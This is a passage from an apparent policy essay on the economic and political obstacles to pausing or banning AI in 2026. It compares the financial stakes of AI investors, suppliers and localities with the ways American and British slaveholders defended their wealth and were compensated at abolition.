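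METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The work was not a controlled experiment, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative.

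Dependence of this kind could help a government that wanted to slow AI development. A rule against using AI agents for AI research would slow the labs down without interrupting service for other users, though the slower pace of new models might eventually affect them too. The labs would object strongly, and inspectors would have to find out what the agents were working on.

### Spending and investment

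The labs also use far more AI than most businesses do. According to EconoTimes, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. These figures are based on list prices, not on what OpenAI paid. Only about a quarter of American businesses reported using AI at all, so AI's share of costs must be far smaller in the economy as a whole than at the labs.

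Suppose that share was 1%. By Hulten's rule, losing half of all AI labor would then lower output by 0.5%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, the formula in the previous section gives a 3.4% drop. Losing so small an input would cause an economic collapse only if the substitutes for it were very poor.

Investment in computing contributes much more to measured growth. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated in September 2025 that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of US GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. The category covers far more than AI, but data centers drove much of the increase. Furman added that the economy would probably still have grown without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown more.

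The 92% figure also doesn't subtract imports. If a company buys a $100,000 server with $70,000 of foreign components, investment rises by $100,000, but GDP rises by only $30,000 because statisticians subtract the imports. The United States imports much of its advanced computing equipment, so data centers add considerably less to American GDP than to investment. Because of these imports, a halt to construction would hurt chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea as well as American builders and electricians.

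This spending creates a large group of suppliers and workers whose income depends on further construction, but it isn't evidence that production depends on AI. A country can spend heavily on data centers before many firms have any use for them, much as Britain built railways ahead of demand in the 1840s.

### Shares and pensions

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (FitzGerald, 2026, *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion*). The listing brings AI into the savings of people who never chose to invest in it. Many Americans have workplace retirement accounts, called 401(k) plans, that often hold index funds. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expects these funds to give savers a stake in Anthropic over time.

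An index fund generally has to buy a company's shares once the company joins the fund's index. Two index providers, FTSE Russell and Nasdaq, changed their rules in 2026 to admit large new listings faster. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) gives December 11 as the likely date for Anthropic to join the Russell 1000 and December 21 for the Nasdaq 100. Analysts at the bank Berenberg estimated that index funds might have to buy over $19 billion of shares in the first month.

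That would be only a little over 1% of Anthropic's value. FitzGerald calculates that funds that follow the S&P 500, which are the most widely held, cannot own the shares before late 2027, partly because of the company's losses. So the listing gives ordinary savers only a small new stake at first.

Investors in the S&P 500 were already exposed to AI through the big technology companies. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee noted in October 2025 that the five largest companies in the index made up close to 30% of its value, the highest share in 50 years. Most of the five were spending heavily on AI or selling the chips for it. The companies also had large businesses in advertising, phones, shopping and ordinary software, which a restriction on AI would leave mostly intact. The 30% is therefore best read as an upper bound on what the index could lose through these shares, and the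 part that depends on AI is smaller.

Share prices are particularly sensitive to a pause because they reflect expected profits. Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion despite its losses, so its investors are paying for future growth. A pause might improve such a company's finances for a while, since it could keep selling existing models without paying to train the next one. But the pause would also reduce the growth its valuation depends on.

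### Local governments and the military

Some local governments rely on AI more directly than most firms do, because data centers provide part of their revenue. Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission, found that data centers provided between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue in five localities with established data center industries. A county that lost close to 31% of its revenue would have to cut schools and services or raise taxes on homes.

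Much of the money comes from a tax on the computers inside the buildings. Computers lose their taxable value within a few years, so a county keeps its revenue only if the owners keep replacing them. A pause on AI training could therefore reduce local revenue even if no data center closed, since companies would have less reason to buy the newest chips. Northern Virginia's data centers also run a lot of ordinary cloud computing, such as websites and company databases, which would continue under any restriction on AI. The 31% measures dependence on data centers, of which dependence on AI is an unknown part.

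These places have few votes in a national legislature, but they can have disproportionate influence because their representatives care intensely about the issue, while a pause affects most other districts only slightly. The US military reportedly kept using Claude during its dispute with Anthropic, which suggests it found the model hard to replace at short notice. However, a dispute with one supplier is little evidence of whether a military could do without AI altogether.

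### Who a pause or a ban would hurt

The table shows the likely effects of a pause and of a ban in late 2026, when most firms still had enough staff to operate without AI.

| Group | Pause on training | Ban on running models |
|---|---|---|
| Most firms that use AI | Lose expected improvements | Lose a useful tool, but can return most work to staff |
| AI labs | Lose their main project, keep their sales | Lose their sales and much of their research capacity |
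| Shareholders and pension savers | Lose heavily if prices assume rapid growth | Lose more, since current revenue goes too |
| Data center builders and suppliers | Lose orders for training clusters | Lose nearly all AI orders |
| Places that tax data centers | Lose revenue gradually as owners replace less equipment | Lose revenue faster, except from ordinary computing |

Even a pause would affect investors and suppliers soon after it began, so financial dependence on AI can create political pressure against restrictions years before production relies on it. In late 2026, a finance minister had more reason to worry that a pause would hurt retirement accounts than that it would stop offices from functioning.

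There is a good case that this financial exposure should not count as dependence. A fall in AI shares would make people poorer, but it would not make any task harder to do. The Nasdaq fell by more than three quarters between 2000 and 2002 as the dot-com bubble burst, yet internet use kept growing each year. After a crash, central banks can cut interest rates and governments can spend more to restore demand, but these measures would not replace the labor that a ban on running models would remove.

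A crash in AI shares could still be costly. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that a fall in share prices on the scale of the dot-com crash would destroy over $20 trillion of American household wealth and lower GDP growth by about two percentage points. A government that expected a pause to cause such losses might well refuse it, just as Germany refused an embargo on Russian gas that it could probably have withstood. But this obstacle depends on share prices, which can change much faster than skills or production methods. If AI shares crashed for some other reason, investors would have less to lose from a restriction, and a pause would be easier to pass.

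## How slaveholders turned an economic stake into political power

For some seventy years, slaveholders in the United States used their political influence to protect the wealth they held in enslaved people. The parallel with AI concerns how owners protect a valuable asset. It doesn't imply that AI systems resemble enslaved people.

### What the owners stood to lose

In 1805 Americans enslaved just over one million people, with a market value of about $300 million. By 1860 they enslaved four million, and the average price had risen from about $300 to about $750, bringing the total value to close to $3 billion. Ransom, in *Causes, Costs and Consequences*, puts this total at 12–15% of the country's real wealth. According to estimates that Ransom reproduces, slavery also provided about a quarter of white people's earnings in the eleven states that later formed the Confederacy, and over 40% in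 Alabama.

The price of an enslaved person reflected what a buyer expected to gain over many years. Economists calculate the most a buyer should pay by adding up each future year's gain, discounted because money that arrives later is worth less than money now. If an owner expected to take $75 a year from someone's labor for twenty years and could earn 8% on other investments, the discounted gains would total about $736. The inputs are invented, but the total is close to the average price in 1860. If the government then announced that it would free everyone in ten years, owners would keep their income for a decade, but the price would fall at once to about $503. Even a 50% chance of such a law would lower the $736 price by about 16%.

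Owners therefore had a reason to fight a law long before it cost them any income. They also had a reason to fight for new territory. The price of a woman included the value of any children she might have, because her owner would own them too, and owners in Virginia could sell people to cotton planters farther west, so a ban on slavery in the western territories threatened their wealth even if they never moved. Prices for enslaved people responded to politics, falling in the first months of the Civil War, well before emancipation. Hallwood (2017), in *Comment*, takes this as a sign that buyers doubted the Confederacy would last.

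High prices also give buyers who have gained very little a reason to oppose restriction. A planter who bought enslaved people in 1860 had already paid the seller for most of the expected gains. He might earn only an ordinary return, but he would lose his capital if slavery ended. The economist Gordon Tullock called this problem the "transitional gains trap" in 1975. People who buy AI shares at today's prices are in a similar position.

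### Extra seats and electoral votes

Some of the slaveholding states' political power came from the Constitution rather than from money. Seats in the House of Representatives are divided among the states by population, and the three-fifths clause counted three-fifths of each state's enslaved people, who could not vote. The clause also gave slaveholding states more votes in presidential elections, because a state has as many electoral votes as it has representatives and senators.

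Historians disagree about how much the three-fifths clause mattered, partly because they compare it with different alternatives. Southern states held 30 of the 65 seats in the first House, or 46%. Rael, in *A Compact for the Good of America?*, calculates that they would have held 18 of 44, or 41%, if enslaved people had not counted at all. Marquette University Law School's *What Difference Did the Constitution’s Three-Fifths Clause Really Make?* (2013) instead compares the clause with counting enslaved people in full. By that standard, it cost the South about ten seats in the 1820s. Both calculations can be right, but the first better measures slaveholders' power, because enslaved people had no say in choosing these representatives and counting them gave their enslavers more weight.

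The extra seats that the three-fifths clause gave slave states could decide a close vote. In March 1820 the House voted 91 to 82 to admit Missouri only if it gradually ended slavery. The Senate opposed the condition, and the next day the House dropped it by 90 to 87. *The Slave Power* (Richards, 2000) attributes seventeen southern seats to the clause at that time. Without those votes, the proslavery side would have lost by 73 to 87 if everyone else had behaved the same way. That is doubtful, because attendance depended partly on how close members expected a vote to be. Rael also cites research in which the clause changed the result of over 55% of roll-call votes in the Congress of 1799–1801, though few of those votes were about slavery.

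The three-fifths clause probably made Thomas Jefferson president, though this is less certain than many historians have assumed. Jefferson beat John Adams in 1800 by 73 electoral votes to 65. Without the thirteen votes that Jefferson owed to the clause and the two that Adams owed to it, Adams would have won by 63 to 60. But *The Three-Fifths Rule and the Presidential Elections of 1800 and 1824* (Rosin, 2018) argues that without the clause Congress would also have chosen a different size for the House. With one seat for every 28,000 people, Jefferson wins by 71 to 70, and with one for every 29,000 the two men tie. At the other ratios Rosin considers, Adams is the certain or likely winner.

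Every state has two senators regardless of population. For decades, Congress kept the numbers of slave and free states close to equal, for example by admitting Maine as a free state alongside Missouri. *The Constitutional Legacy of Slavery* notes that slave states briefly outnumbered free ones in the 1840s. This strength in the Senate gave the South something close to a veto. In 1846 and 1847, the House voted to ban slavery from any land taken from Mexico, and both times the measure failed in the Senate. The balance ended in 1850, when California joined as a free state.

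The three-fifths clause gave slave states extra seats in the House, and AI companies have no equivalent. They have to rely on money and on legislators' wish to keep jobs and tax revenue in their districts, so the same amount of wealth could probably achieve less today than it did for slaveholders in Congress.

### Slaveholders in office

Slaveholders also held many political offices themselves. For *More than 1,800 congressmen once enslaved Black people*, Zauzmer Weil, Blanco and Dominguez (2022) searched census records and other documents for all 5,559 members of Congress born before 1840 and found that about a third had enslaved people at some point in their lives. Twelve of the first eighteen presidents had also enslaved people, eight of them while in office. By Richards's count, slaveholders held the presidency for fifty of the sixty-two years before 1850 and made up nearly 60% of Supreme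 Court justices.

The Missouri Compromise of 1820 closed much of the western territory to slavery. Zauzmer Weil and colleagues found that 44% of slaveholders in Congress voted against it, compared with 25% of other members. When the Senate voted on the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, three of the nine former slaveholders supported it, compared with 35 of the 40 other senators. These figures don't prove that owning people changed how a politician voted, because neither comparison separates ownership from region. A senator from a slave state who owned nobody still had to please slaveholding colleagues and voters.

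*Long Shadow of Slavery* examines southern state legislators after the Civil War. Former slave owners were more likely than other legislators to belong to the Democratic Party, then the conservative party in the South, even after the study adjusted for wealth in land. They also voted differently from other members of their own party. This suggests that slaveholding had some connection with politicians' votes that region, party and general wealth don't explain, though people who chose to own slaves may have held different views to begin with.

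There were plenty of exceptions. Henry Clay, a slaveholder, steered the Missouri Compromise through Congress. John McLean, who had once been a slaveholder, was one of the two Supreme Court justices who dissented from the 1857 Dred Scott ruling that Black Americans were not citizens.

### The gag rule and the Fugitive Slave Act

In the 1830s abolitionists began sending Congress large numbers of petitions against slavery. Many asked Congress to end slavery in the District of Columbia, where its authority was clearest. In May 1836 the House responded with the first gag rule, which set aside all such petitions without printing them or referring them to a committee. The main votes were as follows.

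| Date | Vote in the House | For–against |
|---|---|---|
| May 1836 | First gag rule | 117–68 |
| January 1837 | Renewal | 129–69 |
| December 1837 | Renewal, now also covering the territories | 122–74 |
| December 1838 | Renewal, on the grounds of states' rights | 126–78 |
| January 1840 | Permanent rule against even receiving petitions | 114–108 |
| December 1844 | Repeal | 108–80 |

Southerners did not have the votes to pass the gag rule alone. Jenkins and Stewart (2003), in *The Gag Rule, Congressional Politics, and the Growth of Anti-Slavery Popular Politics*, show that southerners relied on northern Democrats. Vice President Martin Van Buren, a New Yorker, was trying to hold together the party's northern and southern wings, and the rule kept slavery, the issue most likely to split them, off the floor. Most of the northerners who voted for the rule had no wealth in enslaved people and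 supported it to protect their party.

The rule soon backfired. In *Causal inference and American political development* (2019), Jenkins and Stewart explain that its opponents presented it as an attack on white northerners' own right to petition. That right mattered to many northerners who cared little about enslaved people. The American Anti-Slavery Society grew from over 400 local chapters in 1835 to more than 2,000 in 1840, though it was already growing quickly before the rule existed. The antislavery Liberty Party began to run candidates for Congress. It rarely won more than 5% of the vote, but in fifteen northern races for the Congress that repealed the rule, its vote was larger than the gap between the two main candidates.

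Slaveholders' allies lost control of the agenda mainly because voters elected new members of Congress; few members changed their minds. Three-quarters of the House elected in 1842–43 was new. On the final vote, newly elected northern Democrats favored repealing the gag rule by 51 to 21, while those who had served in the previous Congress voted 8 to 4 to keep it.

The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 went beyond keeping slavery off the agenda by making the federal government responsible for capturing people who had escaped to free states. Federal commissioners decided each case without a jury, and the accused person could not testify. A commissioner earned $10 for sending someone back into slavery and $5 for letting them go. Officials could order bystanders to help capture people. Southern politicians, who usually defended states' rights, had obtained a federal law that overrode the laws of northern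 states.

The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 directly protected very little property. The 1850 census recorded about a thousand escapes in the preceding year, out of 3.2 million enslaved people. *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language (2025)* describes the act as a nominal gain for owners that set the states against the federal government. Several northern states passed laws to obstruct it. As with the gag rule, slaveholders won a vote in Congress but turned a distant practice into one that northerners had to take part in.

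### Businesses that depended on slavery

Many people who were not slaveholders also made money from slavery. By the mid-1830s, cotton made up over half of American exports by value. Northern merchants shipped it and sold goods to the planters, and textile mills in New England and Britain depended on it. Banks lent money to buy enslaved people, and insurers sold slaveholders policies that paid out if those people died.

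These businesses had different reasons to defend slavery. A bank that had accepted enslaved people as security for a loan would lose that security if they became free, so its position was close to an owner's. A mill needed cotton, and could keep running if free workers grew it at a tolerable price. Northern manufacturers also wanted policies that planters opposed, such as higher tariffs on imports. In 1860 a bill to give settlers free land won only one vote from the slave states' representatives, Ransom notes, and President Buchanan vetoed it. By then some northern businesses had more to gain from defeating the planters than from helping them.

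Most companies that use AI are more like the mill than the planter. They need AI labor at a reasonable price, but their wealth doesn't depend on AI developers' share prices, so they have less reason than investors to resist a pause.

### How far the "Slave Power" existed

Northern critics called slaveholders' hold on the federal government the "Slave Power". Some meant a deliberate conspiracy, while others meant only that slaveholders had far more influence than their numbers justified. Abraham Lincoln thought the charge had substance. From the 1920s most historians dismissed it. Chauncey Boucher, for example, argued in 1921 that southerners were too divided and too much on the defensive to have carried out any aggressive plan. Richards reopened the question in 2000.

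Slaveholders had great influence without needing a conspiracy. They held a disproportionate share of the highest offices, could usually stop a bill in the Senate, and had something to offer northern politicians who wanted national careers. According to Rael, party leaders favored southerners for federal jobs and judgeships because the leaders needed southern votes in the House. The sceptics have a good case against a conspiracy, since slaveholders belonged to rival parties and disagreed about the Missouri Compromise. The South also never had a majority in the House, even with its extra seats, and could not save the gag rule once its northern allies began losing elections.

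Slaveholders' political power seems to have been closer to a veto than to control of the government, and a veto is enough for owners who want to block a restriction. Slaveholders were good at stopping measures against slavery but much less successful when they asked northerners to help enforce it.

### The West India interest in Britain

British slaveholders had much less formal power. Most of the people they enslaved worked on Caribbean sugar plantations, and the colonies had no seats in Parliament. Owners instead worked through the West India interest, a loose alliance of planters (many of whom lived in Britain), merchants and sympathetic politicians. Before 1832, a rich man could effectively buy a seat in the House of Commons because some constituencies had only a handful of voters. In the 1820s, several dozen of the 658 members had West Indian property or business. Some planters also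 sat in the House of Lords.

London merchants also had a stake in slavery. They lent Caribbean planters money against their estates and future crops, then sold the sugar on commission. If emancipation ruined the planters, the merchants would be left with bad debts. A merchant could therefore have as much reason as a planter to oppose emancipation.

The slaveholding interest was better at delaying laws than at defeating them. In 1792 the Commons voted to abolish the slave trade gradually, but the Lords postponed the question, and Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807. An 1806 act moved toward the ban by stopping British traders from supplying enslaved people to foreign colonies. Its supporters presented it as a wartime measure against Britain's rivals, which made it hard for planters to oppose. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017)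 concludes that campaigners can sometimes shrink an industry through a law that appeals to people for other reasons.

The act of 1807 ended the slave trade but left hundreds of thousands of people enslaved in the colonies. When Thomas Fowell Buxton asked the Commons in 1823 to begin abolishing slavery itself, the government offered resolutions to improve the treatment of enslaved people instead. It left most of these for the colonial assemblies to enact. The assemblies, which planters controlled, delayed, and many of the promised protections never took effect. The West India interest also paid for pamphlets and friendly journalism. Michael Taylor's history *The Interest* (2020) argues that emancipation was far from inevitable.

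The interest lost much of its protection within about a year. A large rebellion in Jamaica that began in December 1831, and the brutal response to it, increased support for abolition in Britain. The Reform Act of 1832 then removed many of the small constituencies where seats were for sale. In 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery and compensate the owners. The resolutions of 1823 had still gained slaveholders ten years by offering better treatment of enslaved people in place of abolition and leaving enforcement to the owners.

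### Why the owners organized and their opponents often did not

The economist Mancur Olson offered a general explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a law benefits everyone in a large group, each member gains whether or not they helped to pass it, so most will leave the work to others. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake suffers less from this problem. Policies with concentrated gains and widely spread costs can therefore survive even if the costs are larger. British sugar duties, for example, favored West Indian planters over foreign competitors and raised the price of sugar, but each household lost too little to make lobbying Parliament worthwhile.

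American slaveholding was highly concentrated in this sense. About 400,000 people owned slaves in 1860, and the average owner had about $7,500 at stake. That was more than fifty times the average yearly earnings of a free white person, including children, in the future Confederate states. Olson's argument would still predict a good deal of free riding in a group of 400,000. Slaveholders overcame it partly because they could already act through state governments and a national party.

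The antislavery movement fits Olson's theory badly. By 1840 the American Anti-Slavery Society had about 200,000 members, most of whom had nothing material to gain from abolition. Olson accepted that his theory was less useful for groups with moral or religious aims. The enslaved had by far the most at stake, but a large stake helps people organize only if they have some means of acting on it, and the law kept the enslaved out of politics. In 1837 the House even voted that they had no right to petition it.

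Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000) that the groups that block economic change are those that fear losing political power. If a reform would enlarge the economy but reduce a ruling group's income, a group that expects to stay in power can allow it and then tax some of the gains. A group that would also lose power would have to rely on others' promises of compensation, which it could not enforce later. In their account, groups that would lose only income either lack the power to stop the change or can arrange to share in the gains.

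Southern politicians feared losing power. During the secession crisis, Senator Louis Wigfall of Texas warned that the free states would soon control both houses of Congress and the Electoral College. Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, later spoke of escaping "the despotism of numbers". The Republicans had promised in 1860 to leave slavery alone in the states where it existed, so Lincoln's election threatened slaveholders' power before it threatened their income. But the two threats are hard to separate, because slaveholders' wealth depended on what buyers expected future governments to do. A loss of power could therefore lower the price of enslaved people immediately.

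The theory also fits emancipation less well than it fits changes that enlarge the economy. Freed people gained enormously, but not in a form that planters could easily tax, and southern crop output had still not returned to its prewar level by 1879. The threat to their income alone gave slaveholders enough reason to resist. The same would be true of AI companies facing a ban, because a ban would reduce output and leave no extra profits to compensate them with.

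Britain fits the theory better. By the time Parliament voted for emancipation, West Indian planters had already lost many of the seats they had been able to buy. They could no longer block emancipation, and compensation was the best outcome they could still get.

Slaveholding families' political influence seems to have outlasted the wealth that emancipation destroyed, which suggests that wealth was not its main source. Bellani, Hager and Maurer (2026), in *The Civil War Reduced Slave Owners’ Economic Power*, studied records of state legislators from 1850 to 1880. In three southern states and Kentucky, legislators from slaveholding families kept winning seats at about the same rate as before emancipation. They also gained about 1.2 committee places relative to other legislators, in legislatures where members of both groups typically sat on several committees. The study uses committee places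 as a measure of influence, although some committees were purely ceremonial.

The evidence that former slaveholders' influence survived is stronger than the evidence that it grew. The richest landowners in two northern states gained about 0.7 places over the same period, and the difference between their gain and the southern one is within the margin of error. The southern gain was also larger during the war than after it, so abolition may not have caused it. But there is no sign that former slaveholders' influence collapsed, as we would expect if political power simply followed money. They still had land, education and connections, and the government that had ended their ownership of slaves still had to deal with them in the legislatures.

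## How Britain and other states paid slaveholders to accept abolition

In 1833 the British Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire. It gave the owners £20 million and let them make the people it was freeing work unpaid for several more years. This was a buyout, a payment to owners in return for, or alongside, the end of a practice they profit from. Other governments arranged buyouts, but taxpayers did not always fund them. In several places the enslaved people themselves compensated their owners with labor, and Haiti paid France decades after its people had freed themselves.

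### Why Parliament acted in 1833

By 1833 the West India interest had lost many of its seats through the Reform Act, and public hostility to slavery was at its height. More than a million people signed petitions against slavery that year, when Great Britain had about 16 million inhabitants. The revolt in Jamaica had also changed what ministers expected to happen if they did nothing. Tens of thousands of enslaved people had joined it, and more than 500 of them had been killed by soldiers or executed by order of the courts.

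Edward Stanley, the colonial secretary, presented the government's plan on May 14, 1833. In Hansard's *Ministerial Proposition*, the official record of the debate, Stanley described public opinion as "a voice so potential, that no Minister can venture to disregard it". He said the milder policy of 1823 had failed because the colonial assemblies had adopted none of the eight draft laws the government sent them to improve the treatment of enslaved people. No assembly had stopped overseers from flogging women. In Demerara, a South American colony where officials kept count, owners reported nearly 200,000 lashes in 1831, in an enslaved population of 58,000.

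### Whether the sugar colonies were already failing

Historians disagree about whether Britain's slave economy was already in decline when abolition began. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies had been declining since American independence disrupted their trade. In his account, British industrialists by 1833 wanted cheap foreign sugar more than protected colonies, so abolition suited them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave colonies were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Drescher thought the ban itself caused the later decline by cutting off the supply of new captives, and he credited abolition to mass campaigning.

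If Parliament merely bought out a failing industry, its success is little evidence that a government could restrict a fast-growing one like AI.

The figures from just before abolition support Williams for some colonies and Drescher for others. *Institutional change* (Engerman 2012) gives average prices for enslaved people between 1823 and 1830 of £45 in Jamaica and £47 in Barbados, but £105 in Trinidad and £115 in British Guiana, which included Demerara. Buyers would not have paid over £100 for a worker in a business they thought had no future. According to the figures Stanley read out, Demerara's sugar output rose by 24% in the roughly nine years before 1832, although its enslaved population fell by 7%.

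Many owners were nevertheless in financial trouble. Stanley described an estate that had once fetched £10,000 and sold in 1832 for no more than the value of its first year's produce. Economic decline may not fully explain that price, since buyers could also see that abolition was coming. As in the United States, the threat of a restriction lowered the value of the property before it affected the income. Stanley estimated that the colonies as a whole were still earning owners about £1.5 million a year.

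Economic decline therefore seems to explain why planters accepted the money better than it explains why Parliament offered it. Many planters were deep in debt and needed cash.

### From a loan to a grant

Stanley first offered the owners a loan of £15 million, equal to ten years of their profits. Enslaved people would become "apprenticed labourers" for twelve years. They would work three-quarters of the day for their former owners in return for food, clothing and lodging, and could earn wages for the remaining quarter. Stanley proposed setting these wages at one-twelfth of the person's price per year, so that someone who saved all of them could buy their freedom after twelve years.

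He left open who would repay the loan. He said that the planter could not justly be made to repay it, so either the British taxpayer or the freed people had to. He saw some advantage in making the freed people contribute, because he thought it would teach them industrious habits. The Spectator reported on June 1 that an extra duty on sugar would raise £600,000 a year to cover the interest. The magazine did not believe that anyone in England expected the planters to repay a shilling, and asked why the government didn't simply call the money compensation.

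By June 10 the government had changed the loan to a gift of £15 million, and that night Stanley asked for £20 million. One member complained that he had changed course three times. Hansard records his explanation. He valued the enslaved people at £40 each, or £30 million in all. The plan would take a quarter of their labor from the owners at once and the rest after twelve years, and he put that loss at nearly £15 million. But he said everyone connected with West Indian property had told him that £15 million was not enough, and that if Parliament offered it they would stop cooperating in the trade on which the colonies depended. For £20 million, they promised to support the plan and to use their influence with the colonial assemblies.

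Stanley admitted that £20 million might be more than the owners were losing. By his calculation, the last £5 million paid for their cooperation.

The owners' threat was mainly financial. Planters owed large sums to London merchants, and John Smith, a banker and MP, warned that forcing emancipation on the planters would damage the revenue enough to "shake the national credit". He also said he could not vote to ruin friends and acquaintances. Ministers had no independent way to tell how much of the threat was bluff. The German government was in a similar position in 2022, when industry told it what an embargo on Russian gas would do.

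The Commons passed the remaining resolutions that week by large majorities. According to The Spectator's *News of the Week*, nobody openly defended slavery itself. In July, a motion to cut the sum back to £15 million failed, and the act became law on August 28, 1833.

### Payment only after the colonies complied

The settlement of 1833 penalized colonies that refused to act, which the policy of 1823 had not done. Owners in a colony could receive no money until the Crown certified that the colony's own laws put abolition into effect.

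The condition delayed payment in some colonies. A later act, UK Parliament's *6° & 7° Gulielmi IV., cap. LXXXII*, records that in August 1836 the Virgin Islands still had no certificate and owners there had received nothing. Barbados was also slow to pass the necessary laws, so owners there waited longer than those in Jamaica.

In the July debate recorded in Hansard, Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in the Commons, argued that owners should get no money until slavery had really ended. Parliament instead paid most of them while the freed people were still apprentices.

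### Apprenticeship

Apprenticeship began on August 1, 1834. The *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* (Irish Statute Book) made every enslaved person aged six or over an apprentice to their former owner. Parliament had cut Stanley's twelve years to six for field workers, ending in 1840, and four for everyone else, ending in 1838. Field workers owed up to 45 hours a week. Apprentices could buy their release at an appraised price, even against the owner's will, but owners could also sell or bequeath the right to an apprentice's labor. Up to a hundred salaried magistrates were to enforce the rules on both sides.

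Stanley defended the apprenticeship scheme as a preparation for freedom. Lord Howick, the prime minister's son and until recently a junior minister in Stanley's department, said it kept people "three parts slaves". The Irish leader Daniel O'Connell moved that apprentices should work for wages, but his motion lost by 324 to 42.

Apprenticeship was worth a great deal to the owners. If we assume twenty years of equal gains and an 8% return on other investments, as in the earlier American example, the first six years would account for 47% of the price. This is an upper limit because the act capped working hours, but it shows how a government can transfer a large part of an asset's value to its owner without spending anything, by taking it from the people who do the work.

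Owners lost up to two of the six years of field labor, and Parliament paid them nothing extra for the loss. Campaigners in Britain publicized floggings and other abuses, and Engerman reports that the magistrates had a reputation for favoring owners. The colonial assemblies ended apprenticeship for everyone on August 1, 1838, the day domestic workers were already due to go free. In the same example, four years of labor would be worth 34% of the price.

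### How the money reached the owners

The government borrowed £15 million from a group of financiers led by Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore. It gave slaveholders the other £5 million directly in new government stock that paid 3.5% a year. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) reconstructs part of this process from the records of the Bank of England, which handled the payments.

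Owners filled in forms that listed the people they held by type of work. A commission in London then divided the £20 million among nineteen colonies, based on how many enslaved people each had registered and slave prices there in the 1820s. It also decided between rival claimants, such as an owner and a lender who held a mortgage on the same people. Successful claimants received a certificate, which they or an agent exchanged for money or stock at the Bank.

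According to University College London's *Raising awareness of the legacies of British slave ownership*, 46,000 slaveholders received payments, and many of them lived in parts of Britain with no obvious link to the Caribbean. In the account that Anson and Bennett studied, nearly half of the payments were under £100. The largest was £14,466, for 474 enslaved people in Mauritius. London merchants and bankers collected much of the money for a commission. One was Sir John Rae Reid, a director and later governor of the Bank of England, whose firm had enslaved 1,229 people in the Virgin Islands.

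Almost all slaveholders who received government stock as compensation sold it quickly. This is consistent with their being short of cash, and it meant compensation did not give them a lasting stake in the British government's finances.

### How much of the loss Britain covered

The commission awarded slaveholders in Mauritius £2,112,632 for 68,613 enslaved people, or £30.79 per person. It awarded those in Barbados £1,734,353 for 82,807 people, or £20.94 per person. Owners in Mauritius received about 50% more per person because prices for enslaved people were higher in colonies with more productive land.

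Anson and Bennett also give £165,143 for the Virgin Islands, but this appears to be the assessed value of the 5,192 people enslaved there rather than the payment. The act of 1836 set aside £3,432,974 for Mauritius, the Cape of Good Hope and the Virgin Islands together. Subtracting the sums for Mauritius and the Cape leaves about £72,941 for the Virgin Islands, or £14.05 for each enslaved person.

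With that correction, the payment comes to about 44% of the assessed value in all three colonies. The table also applies this rate to British Guiana and Jamaica, so their payments are estimates. The last column uses Engerman's figures to compare average sugar output in 1839–46 with that in 1824–33.

| Colony | Average price of an enslaved person | Payment to the owner | Change in sugar output |
|---|---|---|---|
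| British Guiana | £115 | about £51 | −43% |
| Cape of Good Hope | £73 | £32 | no figure |
| Mauritius | £70 | £31 | +54% |
| Barbados | £47 | £21 | +6% |
| Jamaica | £45 | about £20 | −51% |
| Virgin Islands | £32 | £14 | no figure |

If £20 million was 44% of the commission's valuation of everyone freed, that valuation was about £45 million, 50% more than Stanley's £30 million. This helps explain why both sides felt cheated. The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims* describes how the president of St Vincent's governing council protested that the money would not cover mortgaged estates. In Hansard, a member of the Commons called it "enormous compensation". Owners could point out that they received only 44% of the valuation, while critics could add the value of apprenticeship to the payment. In the earlier example, the payment and apprenticeship together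 come to at most 91% of a field worker's price under Parliament's original scheme, and at most 78% after apprenticeship ended early.

Even the £45 million is questionable, because it is based on prices from the 1820s, before the Jamaican revolt and the Reform Act. Anyone who bought an enslaved person in early 1833 would have paid less, because emancipation was already likely. Compensation at the old prices protected owners from a political risk that had already begun to lower market prices.

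The £20 million that Britain paid slaveholders equaled about 5% of national income and about 40% of the government's spending in 1833, which Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* (2020) puts at £48.8 million. Borrowing at 3.5% interest kept the yearly cost to £700,000, or 1.4% of the budget. Britain had no income tax at the time and raised most of its revenue from taxes on goods such as sugar, so poorer households paid a good part of this cost. The common claim that British taxpayers were still paying off the slaveholders in 2015 refers to the last bonds connected with the loan, which the government redeemed that year. Full Fact found that nobody knows how much of the original debt those bonds still contained.

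A payment of 5% of American GDP would now be about $1.6 trillion, slightly more than investors valued Anthropic alone at when it listed in November 2026. A government that wanted to buy out the whole AI industry at market prices would have to spend a far larger share of GDP than Britain did.

### Who paid in other countries

Beauvois's *Compensation as a Driving Force for Abolition* compares abolition across the Americas, with payments converted to pounds. The amounts and years of forced labor in the table come from that comparison.

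| Abolition | Money for owners | Forced labor required by law | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| British colonies, 1834 | £20 million | 4–6 years | Taxpayers and the freed people |
| French colonies, 1848 | £5 million | None | Taxpayers |
| Dutch colonies, 1863 | £1 million | 10 years in Suriname | The Dutch treasury and the freed people |
| Washington, D.C., 1862 | £0.2 million | None | Federal taxpayers |
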